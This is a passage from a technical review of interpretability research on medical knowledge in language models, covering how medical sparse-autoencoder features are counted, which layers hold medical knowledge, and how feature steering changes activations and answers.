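Here $a$ is the number of active passages that the second model picked, and $b$ is the number of inactive passages it wrongly picked. A perfect result scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and the pass mark was 0.7. With twelve passages, one mistake gives 0.85 and passes. Two missed active passages give 0.71 and just pass, while one mistake of each kind gives 0.67 and fails.

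Of the 11,082 features that Shen named this way, 1,772 passed. The second model sorted all twelve passages correctly for 181 of them, made one mistake for 587 and two for 1,004, so more than half only just passed. Some probably passed by luck. If the second model had guessed at random on every passage, it would have passed about 1% of the features, or 2% (about 230) with two names to choose from. The choice of pass mark affects the count even more, since 3,196 names would have passed with an F1 of 0.70 as the standard.

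### When the names disagree

A name can describe a feature fairly well and still leave open whether the feature is medical. Neuronpedia, a public website that displays features with their automatic descriptions, shows this for feature 14706 in a 16,384-feature Gemma Scope dictionary, at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Five language models have described it:

| Describing model | Description, shortened |
|---|---|
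| GPT-4o-mini | Medical professionals and their qualifications |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Biographies of medical professionals, particularly their credentials |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Educational and professional credentials in profiles |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Credentials and careers of medical and healthcare professionals |
| GPT-5 | Profiles of medical professionals, with specialties, training and affiliations |

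Four of the five mention medicine. The words that the feature promotes most include "medical", "clinical" and the German and French words for medicine, which supports those four. But even if they are right, the feature responds to doctors' career histories and has little to do with illness. It belongs in a count of everything related to medicine, but not in a count of features that might help with a diagnosis. It would probably not activate on a patient's message and would fail the contrast filter.

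Feature 4613, at layer 16 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B, is a more straightforward case. All three of its descriptions on Neuronpedia identify it as medical, and it promotes "medical", "healthcare" and "clinics". It fires on 0.438% of tokens in a large general text collection, close to the 0.502% for feature 14706. Someone who saw only the promoted words and firing rates could not tell that feature 14706 is mainly about credentials.

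### The missing count

Fraile Navarro and colleagues used general dictionaries and a clear filter, so they could have counted the features that passed. Their paper and its appendices report only the three features they kept per layer, not the total that passed.

Shen comes closest to a count of medical features. A language model sorted the 1,772 features whose names had passed the naming test into 1,600 with clinical content and 172 for formatting patterns in the trial registry. The 1,600 clinical features are 2.4% of the whole dictionary, 14.4% of the features that Shen named and 90% of those whose names passed.

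The count of 1,600 may be too low, because Shen took the test passages only from the entry criteria of 1,791 trials, and considered only features that were active on at least 30 passages and at most a quarter of them in each half of the data. A feature for a childhood disease that none of these trials mention, for example, was never named. The count may also be too high, because every passage was medical. Shen counts a feature named "time intervals after procedures or events" as clinical, but it might fire just as readily on a recipe or a rental contract. Only a test with non-medical text could show whether it does.

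Counting every feature that fires on clinical text would give a much larger number. At layer 29 of Gemma 3 4B, 3,258 of 16,384 features, or 20%, fired on at least a quarter of the clinical prompts, with strengths comparable to the three medical features. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used these 3,258 features as a control group. Many presumably respond to punctuation, numbers or common verbs, which also appear in non-clinical text. Some are probably medical in the ordinary sense, since the study excluded only its top three medical features from the group.

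The share of features that are medical depends as much on the choice of denominator as on the definition of "medical". In an example with invented numbers, a dictionary has 16,000 features, and a panel of clinicians agrees that 320 of them are medical.

| Denominator | Features | Medical | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 16,000 | 320 | 2% |
| Features that ever fire on a test collection | 8,000 | 320 | 4% |
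| Features active on the word "troponin" in a hospital note | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Features statistically linked to an "emergency" label | 1,200 | 240 | 20% |

All four percentages are correct. The 2% is the medical share of all features in the dictionary, and the 4% is the same share after excluding features that never activate on the test collection. The 30% is the share a reviewer would see when reading the active features for one case. It can be high even if the dictionary has few medical features, because the same few activate repeatedly on clinical text. The 20% depends heavily on the number of labelled cases, since a larger sample makes weaker links detectable and so adds more features to the group.

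Measuring the share by activity would give another figure. If each of the 320 medical features in the example fires on 0.05% of ordinary tokens, an average of 0.16 of them are active per token. With 50 features active at a time, medical features account for about 0.3% of the dictionary's activity on general text.

Even when all of a model's input is medical, the share of features tied to a single category can depend heavily on the threshold used. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) studies a model that reads coded patient records instead of ordinary text. At its sixth layer, 92.2% of features drew more than half of their activations from one category, such as laboratory tests, drugs or diagnoses. At a threshold of 80%, the share fell to 61.9%, and only 4.4% of features activated exclusively on one category.

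### Why 22.6% is not the share of medical features

*Interpretability without actionability* reports that 3,695 of 16,384 features (22.6%) were significantly associated with hazard. This could easily be mistaken for the number of medical features, which the paper does not report.

The study averaged each feature's activation within each of 400 triage cases, 144 hazardous and 256 benign. It then compared the two groups with the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to rank above the other, and corrected for the large number of tests. Both groups are medical, so a general medical feature should fire on both and show no association with hazard. Features unrelated to medicine can easily show one, because the two groups come largely from different sources. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases are messages from real encounters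 with patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme. A feature for the style or length of the physicians' vignettes would therefore count as associated with hazard.

The association can also be very weak. With this many cases and this correction, an AUC of about 0.58, little better than guessing, is enough for a feature to be significant by the usual approximation.

The dictionary is the larger problem. It was trained on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four per feature, all from the same 400 cases. The training data included no recipes, news stories or code, so the features can't represent the model's division between medicine and everything else. The dictionary was also barely sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active on each token, compared with the 30 to 60 that Google recommends for most uses of Gemma Scope 2. When so many features combine to reconstruct one activation,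 many of them vary together, and a single difference between the two groups of cases can appear in hundreds of features.

The 22.6% is the share of one small dictionary's features whose average level differs detectably between two groups of medical texts. Comparing it with Shen's 2.4% therefore doesn't show that medicine takes up ten times as much of Qwen 2.5 7B as it does of Llama.

### How the dictionary changes the count

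The count of medical features also rises as the dictionary widens, because of feature splitting, even though the language model is the same. Whether their share changes depends on how the other subjects split. If the invented dictionary grows from 16,000 to 64,000 features and everything splits evenly, it will have 1,280 medical features and the share will stay at 2%. If most of the new features are for place names and programming, and the medical features only double, the share will fall to 1%. The share could also rise, because a wider dictionary has room for rare diseases that the narrow one left out.

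The training method affects how broad or specific the features are. *Glyph* (2026) describes a dictionary of 8,192 features for medical images, reports and laboratory results, and notes that ordinary TopK autoencoders tend to learn only fine-grained features and miss broader clinical concepts. It uses Matryoshka training to get both, so a count would include a general infection feature and a separate one for pneumonia. Absorption can lower the count, because an infection feature that no longer fires on pneumonia may fall below the 70% threshold in a contrast test and be excluded.

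The share of medical features probably depends most on the text used to train the sparse autoencoder. O'Neill and colleagues' medical dictionaries decompose the same layer of the same models as Gemma Scope, but most of their features are likely to concern medicine or the layout of exam questions. The medical share can therefore differ greatly between dictionaries for the same model. The autoencoder's random initialization also adds some variation.

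For these reasons, the share of medical features describes a dictionary and is a poor measure of how much medicine the model knows. It could still be useful for the widely used dictionaries, for instance when choosing one for clinical work, and estimating it wouldn't require naming every feature. Suppose clinicians judged a random sample of 1,000 features, using both medical and general text, and found 24 to be medical. The 95% confidence interval for the share in the whole dictionary would be about 1.6% to 3.5%.

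### What the selected features can do

Researchers often choose features for what they predict. *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge* (Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the features that fire on a drug's name predict its known side effects. It used 399 drug-reaction pairs, 165 with an established causal link and 234 with no evidence of one. The reactions were acute kidney injury, acute liver injury, heart attack and bleeding in the upper digestive tract.

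They ran each drug name through the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 features, and recorded each feature's highest activation across the name's tokens. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, for each reaction. An L1 penalty set most of the weights to zero, leaving only a few features.

With features from layer 9, the AUC on held-out drugs was 0.957 for kidney injury, 0.902 for liver injury, 0.954 for heart attack and 0.963 for bleeding. Except for liver injury, these results were significantly better than those from asking the model whether the drug causes the reaction and reading the probability of its answer, although Berkowitz and colleagues had done little to improve the question. Small neural networks trained on the raw activations did about as well as the features. Berkowitz and colleagues conclude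 that the dictionary loses very little information, but with only about a hundred drugs per reaction, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two methods perform equally well.

Only 46.6% of the selected features were even "somewhat science related". One of the features for kidney injury responds to footwear and ankles. The researchers speculate that it reflects conditions affecting mobility or circulation, and that a wider dictionary might separate out the relevant part. It seems at least as likely that the feature is unrelated to medicine, because with 131,072 features and so few drugs, some features will separate harmful drugs from harmless ones for non-medical reasons. Spelling could be one such reason, since related drugs often have similar names, as ibuprofen and ketoprofen do. Testing on held-out drugs doesn't rule this out if the training set still contains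 close relatives of those drugs.

To control for this problem, Shen used the 1,600 clinical features to predict whether a trial would be completed or stopped early, again with an L1 penalty. Of these, 162 kept nonzero weights, or 0.25% of the dictionary. They include "mentions specific drug names or drug classes", which is present in 78% of trial protocols, and "specific tumor stage or grade criteria", present in 10%.

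Shen then repeated the procedure with two substitutes for the trained features. One was a random dictionary of the same size, whose 65,536 directions came from a random number generator. The other was the raw activation, with each of its 4,096 numbers treated as a neuron. Shen also made the naming test stricter, using separate protocols for writing the names, choosing between them and scoring them. A harder version of the test included passages on which a feature was only weakly active.

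| Measure | Trained dictionary | Random dictionary | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert attributes detected with F1 above 0.5 (of 167) | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Expert attributes detected with F1 above 0.7 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Names that passed the standard test | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Names that passed the harder test | 25% | 4% | 7% |
| Balanced accuracy on trial completion (50 is chance) | 64.8 | 62.9 | 56.9 |

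The random dictionary predicted trial completion almost as well as the trained one, and the 1.8-point difference is within the margin of error. Predictive success is therefore not evidence that a feature represents anything, which is consistent with the footwear feature. A fifth of the random directions also received names that passed the standard test. This can happen because every direction is most active on some passages, and a language model can often find something those passages share.

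The trained features did clearly better on names and expert labels. In the harder naming test, they passed more than three times as often as the neurons and about six times as often as the random directions. This is the best evidence here that training a dictionary produces features that are more medical than chance would produce. The advantage was smaller when Shen predicted trial size, with 16% of the trained features passing the harder test, compared with 7% of the neurons and 7% of the random directions.

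The comparison with neurons is less informative. Shen kept only the two most active neurons on each token, and 96 of the 4,096 neurons appeared in 1% to 50% of the protocols, so few were available to choose from. These neurons were also entries of the residual stream, whereas Cammarata's argument for readable neurons concerns those inside the feed-forward layers.

All 162 surviving features had passed Shen's original naming test, but fewer than half passed when a model named them again and scored the names on separate protocols. If the same proportion held for all 1,600 clinical features, about 740 would remain, or 1.1% of the dictionary. At the harder test's pass rate, about 400 would remain, or 0.6%. These figures are rough because the 162 aren't a random sample, but they suggest that even the 2.4% share depends on a lenient test.

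## Which layers hold medical knowledge

Most dictionaries decompose a single layer, so researchers have to choose a layer before they can look for medical features. The choice also matters to anyone who wants to correct a fact or change an answer inside the model. Several studies disagree about which layers hold medical knowledge. Of three that examined the same 32-layer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two point to roughly the first ten layers and the third points to the second half. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

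### How researchers test a layer

The crudest method is to remove a layer, so that the residual stream passes through unchanged. If the model's answers about drugs get worse, the model needed that layer, though perhaps only for reading English or following the answer format. A small effect is also ambiguous, because other parts of the network can compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution.

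The result also depends on how researchers score the answer. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on a broad set of exam questions. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options, but removing middle and deep layers also seriously hurt performance when the models had to write out their answers.

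Gradient-based saliency does not alter the model. Researchers calculate how much the loss on a given answer would change if each weight changed slightly, then average this over a layer's weights. The method is quick, but it estimates only the effects of tiny changes, and a layer that doesn't hold the fact can still score high because of the scale of its numbers.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. It needs two similar prompts with different answers. In one pair, a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath most likely has angina, while a patient with chest pain and a cough most likely has pneumonia. Researchers run the angina prompt (the "clean" one) and save its activations. They then run the pneumonia prompt (the "corrupted" one), overwrite the output of one layer with the saved version, and see whether the answer moves back towards angina.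 If $LD$ is the model's score for "angina" minus its score for "pneumonia", the patching effect is

$$P = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $LD$ is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, $P$ is 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference.

Both prompts share their grammar and format, so patching does not detect layers that handle only those, or any medical processing that the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the direction of copying also matters. Copying from clean to corrupted tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether the answer depends on it. If a diagnosis requires signals from two components, restoring only one does not bring back the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it.

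Probes, finally, show where information can be read, whether or not the model uses it.

### Knowledge maps of five models

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, combined layer removal, saliency and patching with UMAP, an algorithm that projects long lists of numbers into a few dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. They ran short sentences such as "A patient takes Atorvastatin" through Llama3.3-70B, Gemma3-27B, MedGemma-27B, Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, and projected the activations at each layer. For Llama3.3-70B, which has 80 layers numbered from 0, the combined map looks like this:

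| Knowledge | Layers |
|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Drug dosage | 0–40, inconclusive |

Marinescu and colleagues conclude that this model processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. In Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, most of their analyses pointed to the second half, so the result doesn't hold for all language models.

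The layer map is uncertain even for Llama. The study has no known answer to check against, so it relies on agreement between methods, but the methods used different questions. For age, the saliency test used a question about when someone legally becomes an adult, and the removal test used one about how long people live around the world. The patching test compared a 75-year-old with memory problems, whose likely diagnosis was dementia, with a 5-year-old, whose likely diagnosis was epilepsy. These questions might well depend on different layers.

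The selection rule also guarantees that every method marks some layers. For saliency, removal and patching, the map shows the layers in the top quarter of each method's values, even if all the values are similar. For UMAP, it shows where the groups separate fastest, which can be far from where they are most distinct. In Llama, the groups were most distinct at layer 63 for symptoms, 58 for diseases and 78 for drugs grouped by specialty, all in the second half of the model.

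The dosage results also include patching effects well outside the range of 0 to 1 where they should normally lie. The best-layer average was 2.64 in Llama and 7.33 in Qwen-32B, where the spread was 12.29. Values like these usually mean the denominator is close to zero. The models probably gave nearly the same answer to the safe and the lethal dose, which left almost no difference for patching to restore.

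The study's best-known finding about drugs is that they group more by medical specialty than by mechanism of action. It rests on the silhouette score,

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is a point's average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means that they overlap. At Llama's best layers, drugs scored 0.19 by specialty and 0.07 by mechanism. The uncertainty was large (0.13 and 0.08), and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.07 on both. But specialty came out ahead in the other three main models and in all six further medical models, so the direction of the difference is fairly consistent. It is also what one would expect from a model trained on text, since drugs for the same specialty appear in the same articles. Both groupings are weak.

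### What the UMAP shapes can support

When the prompts ran through ages from 1 to 100, the points in the projections formed bent paths, and at layer 37 of Llama there was a gap between 17 and 18. Marinescu and colleagues infer that the model encodes age non-linearly and separates minors from adults. When the prompts followed Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, COVID-19 and the lung disease COPD through nine stages from health to death, the path often curved back, with late stages close to early ones.

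UMAP is a poor basis for such claims. It can exaggerate differences between clusters and suggest trajectories that don't exist, according to *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, a paper on biological data. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* defends these projections because they recover real cell types, a defence that supports the drug groups more than the bends and circles. But it also found much higher silhouette scores after projection than in the original data, so the drug scores, which come from a UMAP projection to 30 dimensions, may be inflated.

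The bend in age looks mild in the study's own numbers. Averaged over all layers, a straight-line fit to the projected points explained 98% of the variation in age in Llama and GPT-OSS-120B, 93% in Qwen-32B and 78% in the two Gemma models. The gap at 18 is plausible, since so much text treats adulthood as a legal category. Fitting age to the original activations and looking for a jump at 18 would be a more direct test.

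Distances between the stages, as well as the pictures, support the circular path. If the path led steadily away from health, the stage closest to stage 1 (leaving out stage 2) would be stage 3, but the average was between 5.7 and 7.2 in the five models. However, each stage was represented by only one sentence, so wording may explain part of the result. The healthy stage reads "Someone is healthy with no symptoms." In Parkinson's disease, the stage closest to it at most layers was "Someone is unable to walk without assistance", while most of the stages in between begin with "Someone has". Testing several paraphrases of each stage would show whether the circle reflects the disease or the wording.

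### Drug groups in the early layers

*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model also based on Llama. The models had to choose which of two compounds belongs to a drug group. For "vasoconstrictor agents" the correct answer was ergotamine, and changing the group to "bronchoconstrictor agents" made the other compound correct.

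Patching the residual stream in the first ten layers at the tokens of the group's name affected the answer. The strongest effects came from tokens in the middle of the name, whereas earlier work on general facts had pointed to the last token of the subject. Khwaja and colleagues also patched feed-forward steps in windows of about ten layers. The average maximum effect was 0.76 for the name's tokens, close to the 0.80 for the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

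This follows partly from the design, because copying a token's activation before the first layer amounts to replacing the token. Patching there is bound to have some effect wherever the two names differ. In the example, both names end in "agents", so copying the last token's activation there changes nothing. The effect fades after about layer ten, which is more informative, probably because the model has by then moved the information to other tokens.

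Khwaja and colleagues used probes to distinguish adrenergic alpha-agonists from alpha-antagonists, and central nervous system stimulants from depressants. Probes that used activations summed over the whole name were almost perfect at every layer and before the first layer. Probes on single tokens did much worse. They conclude that the meaning of a drug group is spread over several tokens and is present from the start.

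The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. Each group appeared under one fixed name, and before the first layer a name has the same representation in every prompt. The probe only had to distinguish two strings, which would be as easy with two nonsense words. Training a probe on some names and testing it on unseen synonyms would be a much better test of pharmacological knowledge.

### Where new facts go in, and where jargon comes out

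Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to insert a fact. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 medical exam questions to test edits made in one of four blocks of five layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, edits to layers 4–8 worked best, scoring from 0.433 to 0.583 depending on the text inserted. The same block was best in a smaller Llama model and in Qwen2.5-7B, although edits to Qwen's deep layers also all scored above 0.40.

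Chen and colleagues conclude from this that medical knowledge is mainly stored in shallow layers. But they had chosen questions that the models answered wrongly, so the experiment shows where new facts can be added to a model and gives little evidence of where existing ones are stored. A score of 0.40 is also little better than making no edit, if the layer comparison uses the same score as elsewhere in the paper. That score averages accuracy on the edited questions, on new scenarios that use the same fact, and on unrelated questions that the model already answered correctly. An unedited model gets 0%, 0% and 100%, or 0.333 on average.

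Work on general facts also gives reason to doubt that the best place to edit a fact is where it is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) located facts by a form of activation patching and then edited them. The location of a fact explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success, beyond what the choice of which layer to edit explained.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) pointed to layers at the opposite end of the same Llama model. Keng and Sun compared that model with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text, on choosing the right definition of a medical term from five options and on deciding whether a term in a clinical note was jargon. The general model did slightly better at definitions (76.1% against 74.1%, within the margin of error) and clearly better at spotting jargon (58.8% against 53.1%). UltraMedical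 was overconfident and tended to label ordinary terms as jargon, which accounted for 367 of the 368 cases that only it got wrong.

Keng and Sun then split the score of each answer option into the amounts added directly by each feed-forward step and each attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention step. For definitions, the most accurate components were in layers 17–31, and the top four were the same in both models. Disabling the top 20 reduced accuracy to chance. Spotting jargon depended on many components, each with a small effect. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the strength of the components' effects more than their locations. Reducing the weight of a few components raised UltraMedical's accuracy at spotting jargon to 56.1%.

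This method counts only direct contributions. An early component that computes the meaning of "hydromyelia" for later layers to use would score near zero. The method therefore favours late layers. Keng and Sun also acknowledge that fine-tuning might have reorganised the indirect routes without their detecting it.

### Readable almost everywhere, effective in fewer places

These findings are compatible if information moves through the model. Information about a drug group starts at the tokens of its name in the early layers, attention carries what is needed for the question to the end of the prompt, and late components turn it into an answer. Patching the name's tokens detects the start of this route, and adding up direct contributions detects the end. A probe may succeed at every point along the route, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers have added unless a later layer cancels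 it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested hospital discharge summaries from 17 broad disease categories and found that the AUC of the best single feature for a category was nearly the same from the earliest layers to the latest ones they could test. In the five Qwen models, the AUC at the best depth was 0.80 to 0.92. But adding a category's direction to the residual stream changed those models' answers most at about 60–85% of their depth. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the effect there was more than ten times as large as at other layers where the category was about equally readable. In the six Gemma models, adding the direction had the most effect near the beginning, and the effects were small, so the Qwen range may not apply to other models.

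Research outside medicine has also found that the best layer for reading a feature is not always the best for steering it. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, added a direction for joy to a model with 28 layers. At the last layer, where a probe read emotion best, the direction had no more effect than a random one. Spreading it over four middle and later layers had 26 times the effect of adding it at the last layer. That figure exaggerates the importance of depth, because it compares four interventions with one. A single intervention at layer 18 was about seven times as effective as one at the last layer, but even that difference is uncertain because the test used only 30 prompts. The last layer's weak effect is also unsurprising, since no later layer can act on the change.

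Information can also affect a model's answer in layers where probes can barely detect it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the objects' tokens changed the answer although probes could barely read the count from them, so a search based only on probes would have missed these layers. In the final layer, the count was easy to read from the objects' tokens, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

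*MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) tested probes on questions about medical images and found a gap like the one seen in triage, between the information readable inside a model and the answers it writes. A probe on Gemma-4B, a vision-language model, chose the right answer 79.5% of the time, against 57.1% when the model wrote the answer itself. The probe learned from up to 1,000 solved examples and the model had none, so some of the gap may come from the probe learning patterns specific to the benchmark. In 14 pairs of general and medical models, medical training did not consistently make the answer easier for a probe to read, which fits the jargon result.

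Anyone who wants to monitor a disease category may therefore have many layers to choose from. To change a model's answer, researchers need to test the change at several layers on one set of cases and confirm the best layer on another set.

### Curved encodings and the single direction

Probes, difference-of-means directions (the average activation on one group of texts minus the average on another) and single features all represent a concept as a straight line in activation space, but some concepts may not fit that form. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months as circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles in calendar arithmetic. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) argues, however, that weekdays have a different shape in Llama-3.1-8B.

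Suppose a model placed ages from 0 to 100 along a half circle:

$$\left(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta\right), \qquad \theta = 180^\circ \times \frac{\text{age}}{100}$$

If ages are spaced evenly along a semicircle, with a newborn at (1, 0), a 50-year-old at (0, 1) and a 100-year-old at (−1, 0), the direction from youngest to oldest is horizontal. The horizontal coordinate puts all ages in the right order, so a probe that uses it to separate old from young can have a perfect AUC. But the coordinate changes by only 0.05 between birth and age 10, compared with 0.31 between 50 and 60. Steering is affected more, because moving the newborn halfway towards the 100-year-old gives (0, 0), which is not on the semicircle and matches no age.

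If the stages of a disease form a full circle, with late disease curving back towards health, a straight line cannot preserve even their order. A reading along any line rises and then falls, so an early and a late stage can get the same value. Researchers can compute a difference of means between any two groups, including healthy and dying patients, but the result does not show whether the stages in between lie off the line joining the two means.

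A sparse autoencoder works somewhat better because it can cover a curve with several features, such as one each for infants, adolescents and older adults. Moving a case along the whole range would then mean lowering some features while raising others. This problem affects yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a note concerns a respiratory disease, less than it affects quantities such as age, dose, stage or urgency. Researchers should test a direction for a quantity on intermediate cases as well as on the two extremes that define it.

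## How a feature is steered

Steering changes an activation along a feature's direction while the model runs. Later layers compute from the changed activation, so the answer can change even though the prompt and weights stay the same. Steering the same feature can correct an answer, do nothing or produce nonsense, depending on how, where and how strongly researchers steer.

### Adding, clamping and removing

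As before, $x$ is a token's activation, $d$ a feature's direction and $f$ the feature's strength. The simplest operation adds a fixed multiple of the direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value $c$:

$$x' = x + (c - f)\,d$$

Removing the feature means clamping it to zero:

$$x' = x - f d$$

Adding the feature shifts every token by the same amount. Clamping it to 8 shifts a token by 3 if the feature's strength is already 5, and by 8 if the feature is inactive. Removing it affects only tokens where the feature is active, so removal can't introduce a concept the model has missed.

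A stricter form of removal subtracts everything along the feature's direction $d$, giving $x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) calls this projective steering and notes that it also affects correlated features. Removing a fever feature this way would also weaken an infection feature whose direction overlaps with it.

Suppose an activation is (5, 2.5) and a feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. The feature contributes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). If no other feature is active and the decoder adds no constant, the remaining (2, −1.5) is the reconstruction error. Clamping the feature's strength to 8 replaces (3, 4) with (4.8, 6.4), and adding the error back gives the steered activation, (6.8, 4.9).

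If researchers passed only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the next layer, the result would be (4.8, 6.4). The lost part, (2, −1.5), made up a fifth of the original activation's squared length and may have carried information about the patient. Researchers then couldn't tell whether the steering or the loss had changed the model's answer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) therefore leave the error unchanged when they clamp a feature. The error could be large, since their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were only guaranteed to explain at least 65% of the variance. The formulas above keep the error automatically because they change $x$ only along $d$.

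Templeton and colleagues give strengths as multiples of the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data. When they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to 10 times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. They also clamp features to negative values, which the encoder never produces. When they set a feature for programming errors to −5 times its maximum, the model ignored a bug and predicted what the correct code would have printed. Other studies use different units, so a strength of 5 may be a much larger change in one paper than in another.

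### Layer, position and number of features

Researchers sometimes steer at a different layer from the one the dictionary was trained on, because the best layer for reading a feature is not always the best for steering it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary that Goodfire had trained on layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B, but added its directions at layer 33, where the results were better. This is possible because all layers share the residual stream, although a direction may not mean the same thing at both layers.

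Researchers can also steer at several layers. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) examines a different kind of steering, which scales the numbers that attention uses to find relevant tokens. Raising the scaling factor had an almost all-or-nothing effect, while steering more layers increased the overall change in activations smoothly. These results describe activations, so the model's answers may not change as smoothly.

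The effect of steering also depends on which tokens are steered. Templeton and colleagues steer every token, including those in the question. Anthropic acknowledges that this affects how the model processes the question as well as how it answers. In a triage case, strengthening an urgency feature at every token could change how the model represents "mild headache", whereas steering only the answer tokens would leave its initial representation of the case unchanged.

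Steering a feature sometimes works at only one token position. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Features for the planned rhyme "rabbit" were active on the line break before the second line. Changing them at the line break changed the last word of the second line, but changing them at other tokens had no effect. A failed attempt to steer a feature at one position is therefore weak evidence that the feature is unimportant.

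A single feature may also cover too little of a concept. If the dictionary has split infection into several features, removing the general one can leave the pneumonia feature untouched. Changing a group of features solves this, but the changes add up when the features' directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and researchers add 3 units of each, the activation moves by 4.5 units along each direction. A fair comparison between steering one feature and steering many should keep the total change the same size.

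A feature that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested features for 20 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, including clinical symptom reports and drug dosing. An AI judge rated how strongly the output expressed the concept, on a scale from 0 to 4. They compared steering with the better of two controls, no steering and steering with a random direction.

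| Features chosen by | AUC for detecting the concept | Gain in rating from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | about 0.99 | 2.3 |
| Best AI agent on each measure | about 0.96 | 1.3 |

The agents' features were nearly as good at detection as the expert features but had little more than half the steering effect. Some of the expert features came from public steering presets, which gave them an advantage. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) address the gap between detection and steering by keeping a feature only if the output changes steadily as they vary the steering strength.

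The same formulas work with a difference-of-means direction, which needs no autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with feature steering on seven concepts. Both worked about equally well for two concepts, and only feature steering worked for the other five. However, they had picked concepts for which feature steering was already known to work, and they built each difference-of-means direction from only a few example texts. They expect that with more examples, difference-of-means steering may do as well or better.

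### Why the effect rises and then falls

Steering does little when it is weak and ruins the answer when it is very strong. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on common-sense and arithmetic questions rose as steering got stronger, then began to fall at the highest setting.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain part of this pattern for difference-of-means directions. In their simplified model, steering changes each token's score in proportion to the strength, $z_i(\alpha) = z_i + \alpha m_i$, where $m_i$ is how much the direction favours token $i$. The probability of the token then changes at the rate

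$$\frac{dp_i}{d\alpha} = p_i\,(m_i - \bar m)$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as the direction favours it more than average. But the average keeps rising, because favoured tokens become more likely. Once the average passes $m_i$, the token loses probability again, and only the most favoured token gains at every strength.

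In this invented example, a model is choosing the next word of its advice. The starting scores of "rest", "hospital" and "emergency" are 2, 0 and −4. Adding one unit of an urgency direction raises these scores by 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

| Strength | "rest" | "hospital" | "emergency" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

At a steering strength of 3, the model would probably recommend sending the patient to hospital. At 8, it would write "emergency" and probably repeat the word at the next position, even if that was ungrammatical.

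Real models are more complicated, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in tests on eleven of them. When they steered very strongly towards "medical", the most likely next tokens included "cardiovascular", "clinical" and "patients". A measure of how often the concept appears can therefore keep rising after the answers have become useless to a patient.

At extreme strengths, the prompt has almost no effect. The model rescales activations to a standard size before each step and before the output. In the earlier example, adding 1,000 units of the feature's direction to the activation gives (605, 802.5). Rescaled to length 1, this is (0.602, 0.799), which is almost exactly the feature's direction, so hardly anything remains of the original activation.

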